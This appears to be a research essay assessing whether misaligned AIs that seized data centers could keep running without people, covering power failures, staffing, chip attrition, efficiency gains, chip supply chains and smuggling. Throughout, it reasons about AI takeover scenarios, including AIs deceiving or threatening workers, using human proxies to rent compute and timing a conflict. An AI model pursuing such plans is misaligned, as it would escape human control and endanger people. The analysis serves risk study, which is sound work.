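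Power problems cause more serious outages than cooling does. In a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, power accounted for 45% of operators' most recent outages with a real impact, down from 54% a year earlier (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026, *Annual outage analysis 2026*). The sample was small, at 96 answers. The power equipment that fails most often is the UPS, followed by transfer switches, which move a site from one power source to another, and generators. A site with two days of diesel may therefore lose power in the first minute of a grid outage if the equipment that should start its generators doesn't work.

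In a separate Uptime survey, 92% of respondents thought human error had played at least a minor part in their serious outages, and the leading problem was staff not following procedures. Of the operators that had suffered an impactful outage, 87% believed better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

Although people cause so many failures, the survey doesn't show that AIs would keep a data center running more reliably without them. It counts only the failures that became outages, and leaves out every leaking hose that a technician noticed in time and every pump that someone replaced while the spare was running. AIs could certainly improve on tired staff who skip a step in a checklist, and they could watch thousands of sensors at once. But an AI could not correct the mistake at Aurora without a person or machine there to open the drain valves.

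The figures also come mostly from conventional data centers. Donnellan and colleagues note that how often giant AI sites fail, and why, is not yet well understood. Developers built some of these sites quickly, using designs from cryptocurrency mining with little backup equipment, although newer sites seem to have more. A shortage of generators, transformers and other parts has also led some owners to buy secondhand equipment or substitutes without a track record in data centers, which may have contributed to several failures.

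### The work that people do

Large data centers need hands every day. Technicians replace network cables, server trays (the sliding units that hold the accelerators) and optical modules, the small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light. If a site had a million optical modules and 1% of them failed each year, someone would have to replace about 27 a day. Other staff look after the building, and guards control who enters it. Schedules vary, but a typical one looks like this:

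| How often | Typical work | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Replace cables, optical modules and trays; look for leaks; answer alarms; guard the site | Software works around most single faults, but capacity shrinks |
| Monthly | Start the generators; test the coolant; check filters and batteries | Backup equipment may fail unnoticed; dirt and corrosion build up |
| Yearly | Service chillers, pumps and breakers; run generators under heavy load; prepare towers for winter | The risk of losing a whole hall rises |
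| Every several years | Replace batteries, pumps and worn valves | Spares run out and cooling or backup power fails |

Coolant needs careful maintenance because the channels in a cold plate can be narrower than a millimeter, and bacteria, rust or the wrong mix of chemicals can clog them. A clogged plate cools its chip less effectively, and because the chips on a loop share coolant, bad coolant can cause this problem for all of them.

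Software is very good at working around small failures, for example by sending data over a different cable or no longer using a broken server. AI training runs already stop and restart repeatedly because of broken components. If daily repairs stopped, the AIs could therefore keep running for a long time, losing a little capacity each week.

Shared equipment is different because extra coolant for one rack can leave less for the others. In the allocation model described above, six racks draw on a single pumping unit with a fixed total flow. AIs with access to the valves could move their work to the coolest racks and give those racks more of the flow. They would have to avoid opening a valve too fast, which can create pressure surges that exceed what the pipes can take. If the pumping unit failed, all six racks would lose their coolant flow.

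### How many people a site needs

The permanent workforce is small. When Fortune (2026) reported from Hyperion, Meta's campus in rural Louisiana, thousands of construction workers were on site, but Meta had promised 500 or more permanent jobs when it announced the project in 2024. If the campus reaches 2 GW with 500 employees, it will have about 4 MW of equipment, or roughly 2,000 accelerators, per employee. Microsoft gave similar figures for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with about 500 full-time employees for the first data center and about 800 once a second one opened.

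Data-center job counts are hard to compare. Published figures for permanent jobs at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, have ranged from about 100 to about 1,700. Some of that gap may come from differences in who is counted, because a campus can have employees of the developer, the cloud company and the building's owner, as well as contractors for security, cleaning and electrical work. Engineers from the companies that make the chillers, generators and servers come only when needed, so they are not included in counts of permanent jobs.

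Few of a data center's employees are on site at any one moment. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes the equivalent of 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If the shifts of all 500 workers were spread evenly across the week, about 120 would be present at a time, though fewer usually work nights and weekends.

With a crew of that size, a few dozen people could shut the site down by hand or stop coming to work. But a misaligned AI population would need the cooperation of only a few hundred people to keep one campus running for a while, far fewer than the tens of millions who sustain the world's AI systems. Those few hundred would still run out of spare parts, and most could not rebuild a large chiller without its manufacturer.

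### Meta's robot technicians

Meta is trying to automate some of this work. Wired reported in August 2026, based on interviews with current and former Meta workers, that the company was testing robots at its data centers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) gives the details. Two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have practiced cabling at the campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing a single arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on. At the Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components by pulling them out and pushing them back in to restore the connection. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the Ohio machine as an arm on a kind of scissor lift.

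Simpler machines are already in use. Some move heavy racks or take inventory, and one only presses the power button on a small computer.

The arms are slower than technicians and work under human supervision. The inventory robots can have trouble at corners and around cables, and their grayscale cameras cannot distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complained about the time robots spend recharging and about having to move some of them between buildings by hand. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. These are the kind of AI racks that the lab-bound population would run on. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

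One unnamed Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Meta says publicly that the country has a major shortage of skilled workers and that "we need more workers, not fewer". Both can be true, because a company building data centers this quickly could automate much of each technician's job and still hire more technicians. It will need electricians and plumbers in any case.

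A data center keeps running only until an essential task comes due that nobody can do, so the AIs would not be 80% of the way to independence even if the 80% estimate proved right for every job on the site. Suppose robots could replace every cable, tray and optical module, but only people could rebuild the pumps, and the pumps and their spares lasted three years. Without people, the AIs could then run for at most three years, and someone would also have to repair the robots.

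In a conflict, partial automation would still slow the loss of capacity from small faults and reduce the number of people the AIs had to persuade, deceive or threaten. If it cut the staff from 500 to 100, each worker left would be harder for both the AIs and the company to replace. The remaining work would probably be the hardest to automate, such as tracing an unfamiliar fault, working on high-voltage equipment or lifting a damaged chiller out of a building.

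### Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran damaged data centers far beyond what maintenance plans cover. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

Morocco World News reports that fire crews at one of the struck sites in the Emirates shut off the power to the building and its generators while they fought the blaze. The crews had the authority and a good reason to do this, so the site's backup power was of no use.

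AWS first expected to restore connections within several hours, but the damage spread and it raised the estimate to at least a day. AWS said in a statement published by 404 Media that the work required repairs to facilities, cooling and power systems, coordination with local authorities and a careful check that its staff would be safe. More strikes followed, and by the time of an uneasy truce the expected repair time had grown to months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

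In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently of each other. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, but it was still replacing the damaged equipment six months after the first Iranian strikes.

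Most of its customers recovered much sooner, by restoring backups or copying surviving data to other regions. A lab-bound AI population could do the same if its developer had working computers elsewhere, so outsiders who wanted to stop it by force would have to reach every large site it could use. But the customers depended on people who had kept the power and cooling on in the data centers they moved to. The usual methods of switching to spare equipment failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). AIs that had seized a single campus would have nowhere else to go if it were damaged, and they would need builders, electricians and a truce to repair it.

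## How long existing chips would last without replacements

If the AIs kept their power, cooling and repair crews but nobody would sell them more accelerators, their stock would shrink by attrition, the gradual and permanent loss of equipment without replacement. Published estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to several decades. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different events, which the table lists separately.

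| Event | Example | Effect on the stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | One chip returns an error, and a job running on thousands of chips stops | None, once the job restarts |
| Repairable fault | A GPU stops responding until software resets it, or a cable needs replacing | A temporary loss, if someone can do the repair |
| Permanent failure | The chip or its memory stays broken after every reset | One chip fewer |
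| Economic obsolescence | The chip works but costs more to run than it earns | None, unless the owner retires it |

The shortest estimates depend heavily on obsolescence. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar of Princeton University put the useful life at one to three years, counting both physical wear and rapid technical progress. The evidence for wear was an unnamed Google architect's remark that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the remark to an anonymous investor's screenshot of what looks like a paid interview with an industry insider.

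AI hardware loses its commercial value quickly. Fortune describes an analysis in which an Nvidia H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth, although the equipment can physically run much longer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. AIs that could not buy better chips would have no reason to discard such a chip unless they were short of power.

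Even companies that can buy new chips keep old ones for a long time. *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts for its A100 chips into 2029. Cloud companies retired three older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch, and *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that none were retired because the chips had stopped working.

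### Failure records from AI clusters

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of the stops were unexpected. Meta attributed 148 of those to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Scaling these 220 events up to a full year gives

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year.

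As Zeoli points out, Meta counted interrupted jobs, not discarded chips, though people often repeat the result as a 9% failure rate. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) gives the same figure for GPUs, from the data scientist David Bader, and about 5% for ordinary processors (CPUs). Despite the interruptions, Meta's run spent over 90% of its time on useful training, and only three problems needed significant manual work.

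Later studies also found frequent faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which memory was the leading cause of interruptions, at 22.9%. The share of interruptions caused by faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7.4%, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate malfunctioning chips. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to just seven servers, and some of those investigations took days.

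Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. If each failure had destroyed a chip, the annual loss rate would be 22%. However, the most common failure, an error in the links between GPUs, normally needs only a reset. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, so a few bad machines can make a whole cluster look unreliable.

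Records of actual replacements are rarer and show much lower rates. The Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois has 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) explains that these GPUs can substitute spare rows of memory for faulty ones, and that staff replace a GPU if this repeatedly fails. Zeoli reports six replacements among Delta's A100s and H100s, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. These samples are tiny, and the H100 figure works out at two cards in less than five months.

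A cluster of old chips did about as well. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, bought 128 used V100 GPUs, tested them to remove bad ones and ran them for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. Of the eight parts that failed, five were CPUs, two were network cards and only one was a GPU.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking stock

The simplest model of attrition assumes that the same fraction of the surviving chips fails permanently each year:

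N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of chips at the start, N(t) is the number left after t years, λ is the yearly loss rate and e is about 2.718. Half the chips are left after 0.693 ÷ λ years, or 7.7 years at a loss rate of 9%.

| Yearly loss rate (λ) | Half left after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, close to Delta's H100 replacements | 87 years | 96% | 92% |
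| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 74% |
| 9%, the common reading of Llama 3 | 7.7 years | 64% | 41% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 37% | 14% |

Counting every logged fault as a dead chip greatly overstates how fast the stock would shrink, because most of the affected servers return to service and one bad server can cause many of the faults. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 times a year. If each failure permanently disabled one GPU, half the GPUs would be gone in about two and a half years.

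Losses would also include chips that people repair today but the AIs could not, as well as those that people replace. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If 3% of a cut-off population's servers failed each month and the AIs could not fix a fifth of those, they would lose about 7% of their servers a year. This is close to the Llama 3 figure, though for a different reason.

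### What would fail before the chips

An accelerator also needs a working CPU, network connection, power supply and cooling loop. If nobody can move parts between servers, the loss rates of all these components add up. Suppose that each year 1% of accelerators fail, 3% lose their CPU, 3% lose their network connection and 5% lose power or cooling. The total is 12% a year, so half the accelerators would be out of use in under six years, although nearly all of them would still work.

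In the used-GPU cluster, which had 16 servers with two CPUs each, about 16% of the CPUs failed in a year, compared with less than 1% of the GPUs. Each failed CPU could have idled four working GPUs if nobody had replaced it.

Network parts fail often in large clusters because there are so many of them. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure in under half an hour. Software can route around many of these faults. Power supplies caused only three of the Llama 3 interruptions, and servers usually have a spare one. Failures of shared pumps are more serious and could end the AIs' operation while most of the chips still worked.

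### Making the chips last

AIs that knew they could get no more chips would probably treat them more carefully than a company in a hurry does. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provides evidence that cooling helps chips last longer. Cold air entered its cabinets from below, and *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyzes records of 19,319 Titan GPUs over nearly seven years, found that GPUs in the top cages were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. Six-year survival was over 90% in the best positions but only somewhat over 60% in the worst.

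The AIs could also run their chips in shifts. If they used a tenth of the stock at a time and unused chips did not age, the stock might last up to ten times as long. Stored electronics do age, for example through corrosion, so the real gain would be smaller.

Spares keep capacity steady while some machines are out of service. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems like Delta would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Better software can reduce that need. *SIGMA*, a 2025 report on a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, describes how automated fault handling raised the share of accelerators available for work from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last.

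The AIs could salvage chips by combining the working parts of several broken servers or by collecting chips that other people had discarded. Old V100 chips now sell for about $60 each in bulk, but they use much more electricity for the same work. Cao and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, electricity costs about 40 times as much per token on V100s as on B200s. Such chips would therefore be a poor substitute wherever electricity was scarcer than chips. People or machines would also have to do the physical work of salvaging them.

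### Five to seven years or several decades

Heninger's figure of five to seven years, from the AI Impacts post, matches how often ordinary data centers replace CPUs, but owners choose when to replace hardware and may do so long before it stops working. Cloud companies kept some GPU models in service until eight or nine years after launch, although the individual chips may have been younger. Most of the well-cooled GPUs in Titan were still working after six years.

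Some GPUs could plausibly last for decades, but no large set of chips comparable to today's accelerators has been tested for that long. Nvidia's first data-center GPUs date only from 2007, and they drew far less power than today's accelerators. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay "Foom and Doom", which concerns a sudden rise of very powerful AI, claimed that GPUs reportedly last for decades and argued that an AI with no way to make more would keep them free of dust and well below their rated temperature.

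A few years of good data cannot establish how long existing chips would last, because the loss rate may rise as they age. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports many more failures in Titan's older batch of GPUs than in its newer one, so a single constant rate would describe the machine's failures poorly.

To see how much aging could matter, suppose 5% of a stock fails in its first three years. At a constant rate, 81% would be left after 12 years. Engineers often use a different formula for parts that wear out:

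N(t) = N₀e^(−(t/τ)^β)

where τ sets the time scale and a β above 1 means that the loss rate rises with age. With β = 3 and the same 5% loss in the first three years, 66% would be left after six years, 25% after nine and only 4% after 12. The first three years look equally good in both cases. Five to seven years is therefore probably too short for a well-kept stock, but several decades is a guess.

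### Building a chip factory later

These long lifetimes make it more plausible that the AIs could start a conflict before they were able to make chips, if they expected to learn how before too many of the existing ones failed. Waiting until a chip factory was ready would also be risky, because people might shut the AIs down in the meantime or build a rival AI with different goals.

How long the existing chips would last depends on how few the AIs could manage with. If a fraction f of the stock is enough, the stock lasts ln(1/f) ÷ λ years, where ln is the natural logarithm and λ is the yearly loss rate. The AIs would have a tenth of their chips left after about 26 years at a 9% yearly loss, or about 12 years at 20%. Unless the chips wore out together, the AIs would have many years to build an industry to replace them, which is good support for the reply as far as chips are concerned.

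The commenter on Byrnes's essay took the idea further and imagined that every human had died, leaving one human-level AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. In this scenario, the AI could collect GPUs from houses and data centers, run a copy of itself on each, and build more robots from scrap. An opponent objected that the power grid would fail within days, then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty. The example depends on robots good enough to repair each other and on a small population that can keep running on scavenged parts.

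If people were still alive, the AIs could not simply take over other companies' data centers. They would have their own aging chips, while outsiders kept the rest of the world's computing power and the factories that make more chips. Chips that lasted a long time would keep the AIs running, but the AIs could still fall behind quite quickly. If the outsiders' stock doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, while the AIs' stock would at best stay the same size.

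### More copies on fewer chips

Better software could offset the loss of chips. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, store a model's numbers less precisely, or schedule work so that chips spend less time idle. If each chip could run twice as many copies after a year and 9% of the chips had failed, the remaining chips could run 82% more copies than the original set did. In the model above, an efficiency gain of about 10% a year would cancel a 9% loss rate.

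The best-known estimate of such progress is far higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls each year by a factor of between one (no improvement) and fifty, with a central estimate of about six. The paper combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then compared models of the same family trained with different amounts of computation to separate the effect of better methods from that of more hardware.

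This figure is for training, so it does not mean the same chips could run six times as many copies each year. The gain in training efficiency would let the AIs train a replacement for themselves on a shrinking stock of chips, or train a better successor. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year if training computation stayed fixed. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. AIs without new chips might therefore improve at around half the usual pace.

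*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better methods cut the cost of running a model 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. It describes the estimate as imperfect because it comes from two tests and a short run of openly available models. At that rate, and with a 9% annual loss of chips, the AIs would have 64% of their chips after five years but could run over 200 times as many copies. At the bottom of the range, they could run five or six times as many.

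Some of those savings require extra training first. The same work cites an estimate that cutting the computation needed to run a model by a factor of ten takes between ten and a hundred times as much training computation. AIs with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert that computation from their other work.

Past gains in training efficiency also depended on growing amounts of hardware. Of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 2,700-fold to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. The AIs could not count on making a comparable discovery by any particular date.

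Only about a 2.6-fold part of the 2012–2023 gain was independent of scale, which is 0.09 a year in the same logarithmic units as λ. If the compute needed to run each copy fell only that fast, the reduction would almost exactly offset a 9% yearly loss of chips, and the number of copies would stay flat.

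## Factories, materials and know-how for making new chips

Better software can get more work out of aging chips, but eventually the AIs would need new ones, and no leading AI developer can yet make them. An accelerator passes through factories in several countries before it reaches a data center, and at some stages only one to three companies in the world can do the work.

### From quartz to a working server

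Miners near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, dig some of the purest quartz in the world, which manufacturers shape into crucibles. Other companies refine silicon until almost no impurities remain. Wafer makers melt this silicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400 °C, slowly pull out a single large crystal, then slice and polish it into wafers, which are discs 300 mm across.

A fab builds the circuits on the wafer in layers. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the material below or add thin films of metal and insulator. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, and an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the lithography machine makes by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second.

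Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical wires. In the packaging stage, a machine mounts several of these stacks next to the processor on a base with very fine wiring. Contract manufacturers then assemble the packages into servers.

The times in the table are rough, and they leave out any wait for a free production slot.

| Stage | Main firms | Typical time |
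|---|---|---|
| Pure quartz for crucibles | Sibelco (Belgium) and The Quartz Corp (Norway and France), both mining at Spruce Pine | Weeks |
| Refined silicon | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US), Tokuyama (Japan) | Weeks |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany) | 1–3 months |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf (both Germany) | 1–2 years |
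| Processor fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | 3–5 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 4–6 months |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | 1–2 months |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan) | 1–2 months |

A blank wafer therefore takes roughly five to nine months to become part of a server, if the memory is ready when the processor is. The wait for a production slot can be longer than the work itself. As Cotra and Lee discuss, AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors for other firms.

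The AIs would need surprisingly few wafers to maintain themselves. A large accelerator uses two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimeters each. A wafer has room for around 60 such pieces, and if 60% of them work, that is enough for 18 accelerators. If a 1 GW site has 500,000 accelerators and loses 9% a year, it needs 45,000 replacements:

45,000 ÷ 18 = 2,500 wafers a year, or about seven a day.

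A big commercial fab can process that many wafers in a few days. Making fewer chips would let the AIs use much less silicon, but it would hardly simplify production, because even a fab that makes only seven wafers a day needs every type of machine, and each type needs its own spare parts, chemicals and specialists.

The AIs could simplify the factory by settling for older chip designs. TSMC made Nvidia's 2017 V100 without EUV light, using an earlier kind of lithography machine that Nikon also sells. V100s use so much power that this would suit only AIs with plenty of electricity. ASML would no longer be the only possible supplier of the lithography machines, but most of the other stages would remain.

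### Developers that design their own chips

Many AI companies now design their own accelerators, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic joined Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google when it announced plans for its own chip in August 2026, according to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026). These companies still have to send their designs to a fab to be manufactured, and Google's chips depend on TSMC just as Nvidia's do.

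AI has already made chip design faster. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom designed an accelerator called Jalapeño in nine months by automating some manual work with AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Anthropic plans simulations in which its model Claude can learn to test new designs. One method, formal verification, checks a design against every combination of conditions it could meet. An AI can practice this without manufacturing anything, so an AI population confined to one lab might become very good at it and still be unable to make chips.

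A second manufacturer makes the supply of new chips a little harder to cut off. Anthropic has reportedly considered Samsung, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* describes a plan to use Samsung as well as TSMC. Outsiders would then have to stop two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea. But both buy their EUV machines from ASML, so their supplies aren't fully separate.

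TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has approved investments of up to $500 million each in two of its customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026). The investments give TSMC a financial interest in the developers' success but don't give the developers any control over TSMC's fabs.

### Terafab

The most serious attempt by an AI developer to own a fab is Terafab, a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* reports that construction began in April 2026 at Tesla's campus in Austin, and that a larger complex in Grimes County is to have more than 100 million square feet and at least 3,000 jobs.

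Elon Musk said in October that the venture aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. That is a little over two years after work began in Austin. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). TSMC, despite decades of experience, took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production at its first advanced fab in Arizona.

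Terafab's long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing power a year. At 2 kW per accelerator, that is 500 million accelerators, which would take about 28 million wafers at 18 accelerators per wafer. TSMC's whole network can process about 17 million wafers a year. Terafab's initial investment of $16.8 billion would pay for roughly one advanced fab, so the venture is far from its goal.

Even a much smaller Terafab would matter to the dependence argument, because its staff would work for the AI developer's parent company or its partner, and the AIs could influence chip production through these colleagues. The AIs would still depend on other companies for wafers, gases, spare parts and visiting engineers. A single factory would also be hard to hide, especially one with 100 million square feet of space.

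How quickly anyone can build a fab depends partly on getting permission. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that rich countries build slowly largely because they restrict construction, and cites how fast China and Dubai have built whole cities. He argues that high profits would persuade more places to allow fast construction. This seems right for the building itself, and AI companies can already offer those profits. But once the building is finished, its owner still has to wait for lithography machines, and the people who install them have to get more than a thousand steps to work together.

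### Export controls and smuggled computers

The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since 2022. How well those controls have worked is some evidence of how well outsiders could deny chips to a misaligned AI population.

Some chips get past the controls. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Smuggling is hard to stop partly because Nvidia doesn't sell most of its chips directly to the people who use them. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that, according to Huang, Nvidia sells to computer companies, which combine its chips with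 parts from other suppliers. A smuggler can then buy a finished computer from someone further down the supply chain.

Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia was still investigating, and Huang said it had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department was also investigating. Whatever it finds, the case shows how long a middleman can keep a manufacturer unsure where its products have gone.

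A small amount of smuggling could be enough to maintain an existing site. Suppose the world makes 10 million accelerators a year and smugglers divert 1% of them. Those 100,000 accelerators are more than twice the 45,000 that the 1 GW site in the earlier example needs each year to replace its losses. But they would let the site grow by only about 11% a year after replacements, while companies that could buy openly might double their stock. Controls that let some chips through are therefore much better at limiting growth than at shrinking an existing stock.

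Smuggling computers would be harder for the AIs than for Chinese buyers in some ways. Chinese buyers can install smuggled computers in ordinary data centers, with local staff and electricity, and their government doesn't need to stop them. AIs under siege at a known campus would have to get truckloads of servers past whoever was guarding the road. They might do better using computers remotely, which also worries lawmakers. People acting for them could rent accelerators elsewhere, so nobody would have to move any hardware.

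Smuggling also requires a working chip industry to steal from. It could keep the AIs supplied during a conflict in which most of the economy kept running, but not after a catastrophe that emptied the fabs.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Fabs use helium to draw heat away from wafers during production. Neon would also work but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to the physicist Moses Chan in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Qatar normally produces about 30% of the world's helium, but in 2026 the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off that supply. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure.

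Taiwan was badly exposed because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Other governments then protected their own supplies. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China restricted exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) interprets China's move as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last.

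Yet chipmaking continued. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Earlier in the year, the memory maker SK Hynix said it had enough helium in stock and almost no chance of being affected. Polar Semiconductor, in Minnesota, had three helium suppliers, and only one restricted deliveries. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace she had not heard of any company shutting down its plants.

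CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* described the helium shortage as continuing in October, seven months after the strikes. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials that month, and that one of its officials called the gas a possible "single point of failure". The United States had finished selling its strategic helium reserve two years earlier.

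Taiwan's fabs are also vulnerable to fuel shortages. Imported natural gas generates nearly half of the island's electricity, and before the war about a third of that gas came from Qatar. Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of gas. If the island ran short of power, a fab would have to stop even if it had plenty of helium.

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine and halted production at both companies that mine quartz there. Sibelco restarted about two weeks later, before wafer makers had used up their stocks.

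These episodes are evidence against the idea that chipmaking would collapse if it lost any one input, but they are weaker evidence about whether AIs could make chips alone. Taiwan survived the loss of Qatari helium because companies had stocks and Americans were willing to sell. An AI-run fab could also keep stocks, and it might need only a little helium to make seven wafers a day. But if outsiders refused to trade with it, the AIs would have to extract helium from natural gas themselves and produce every other material they ran out of.

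### Whether AIs could restart the fabs

Even if the AIs had the factories and materials, they would still need to know how to use them. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that people have but have not written down.

In the conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain, and asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the fabs. Lee thinks it could quite possibly take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know specific details, such as which settings stop a certain machine from causing a certain fault.

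Cotra replies that AI companies might already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra also suggests that the AIs might be intelligent enough to relearn it by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error.

#### Would automating a fab pay?

Lee doubted that replacing a fab's workers would be hugely profitable, unless it made the fab run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, added that efforts to expand American chipmaking keep running into a shortage of trained people. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the hard part was transferring Taiwanese experts' knowledge and that routine tasks were mostly automated already.

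If Lee is right about the obstacle, companies have more reason to train AI on that knowledge. They may not succeed, but somebody will pay to solve the problem of moving experts' skills to new factories.

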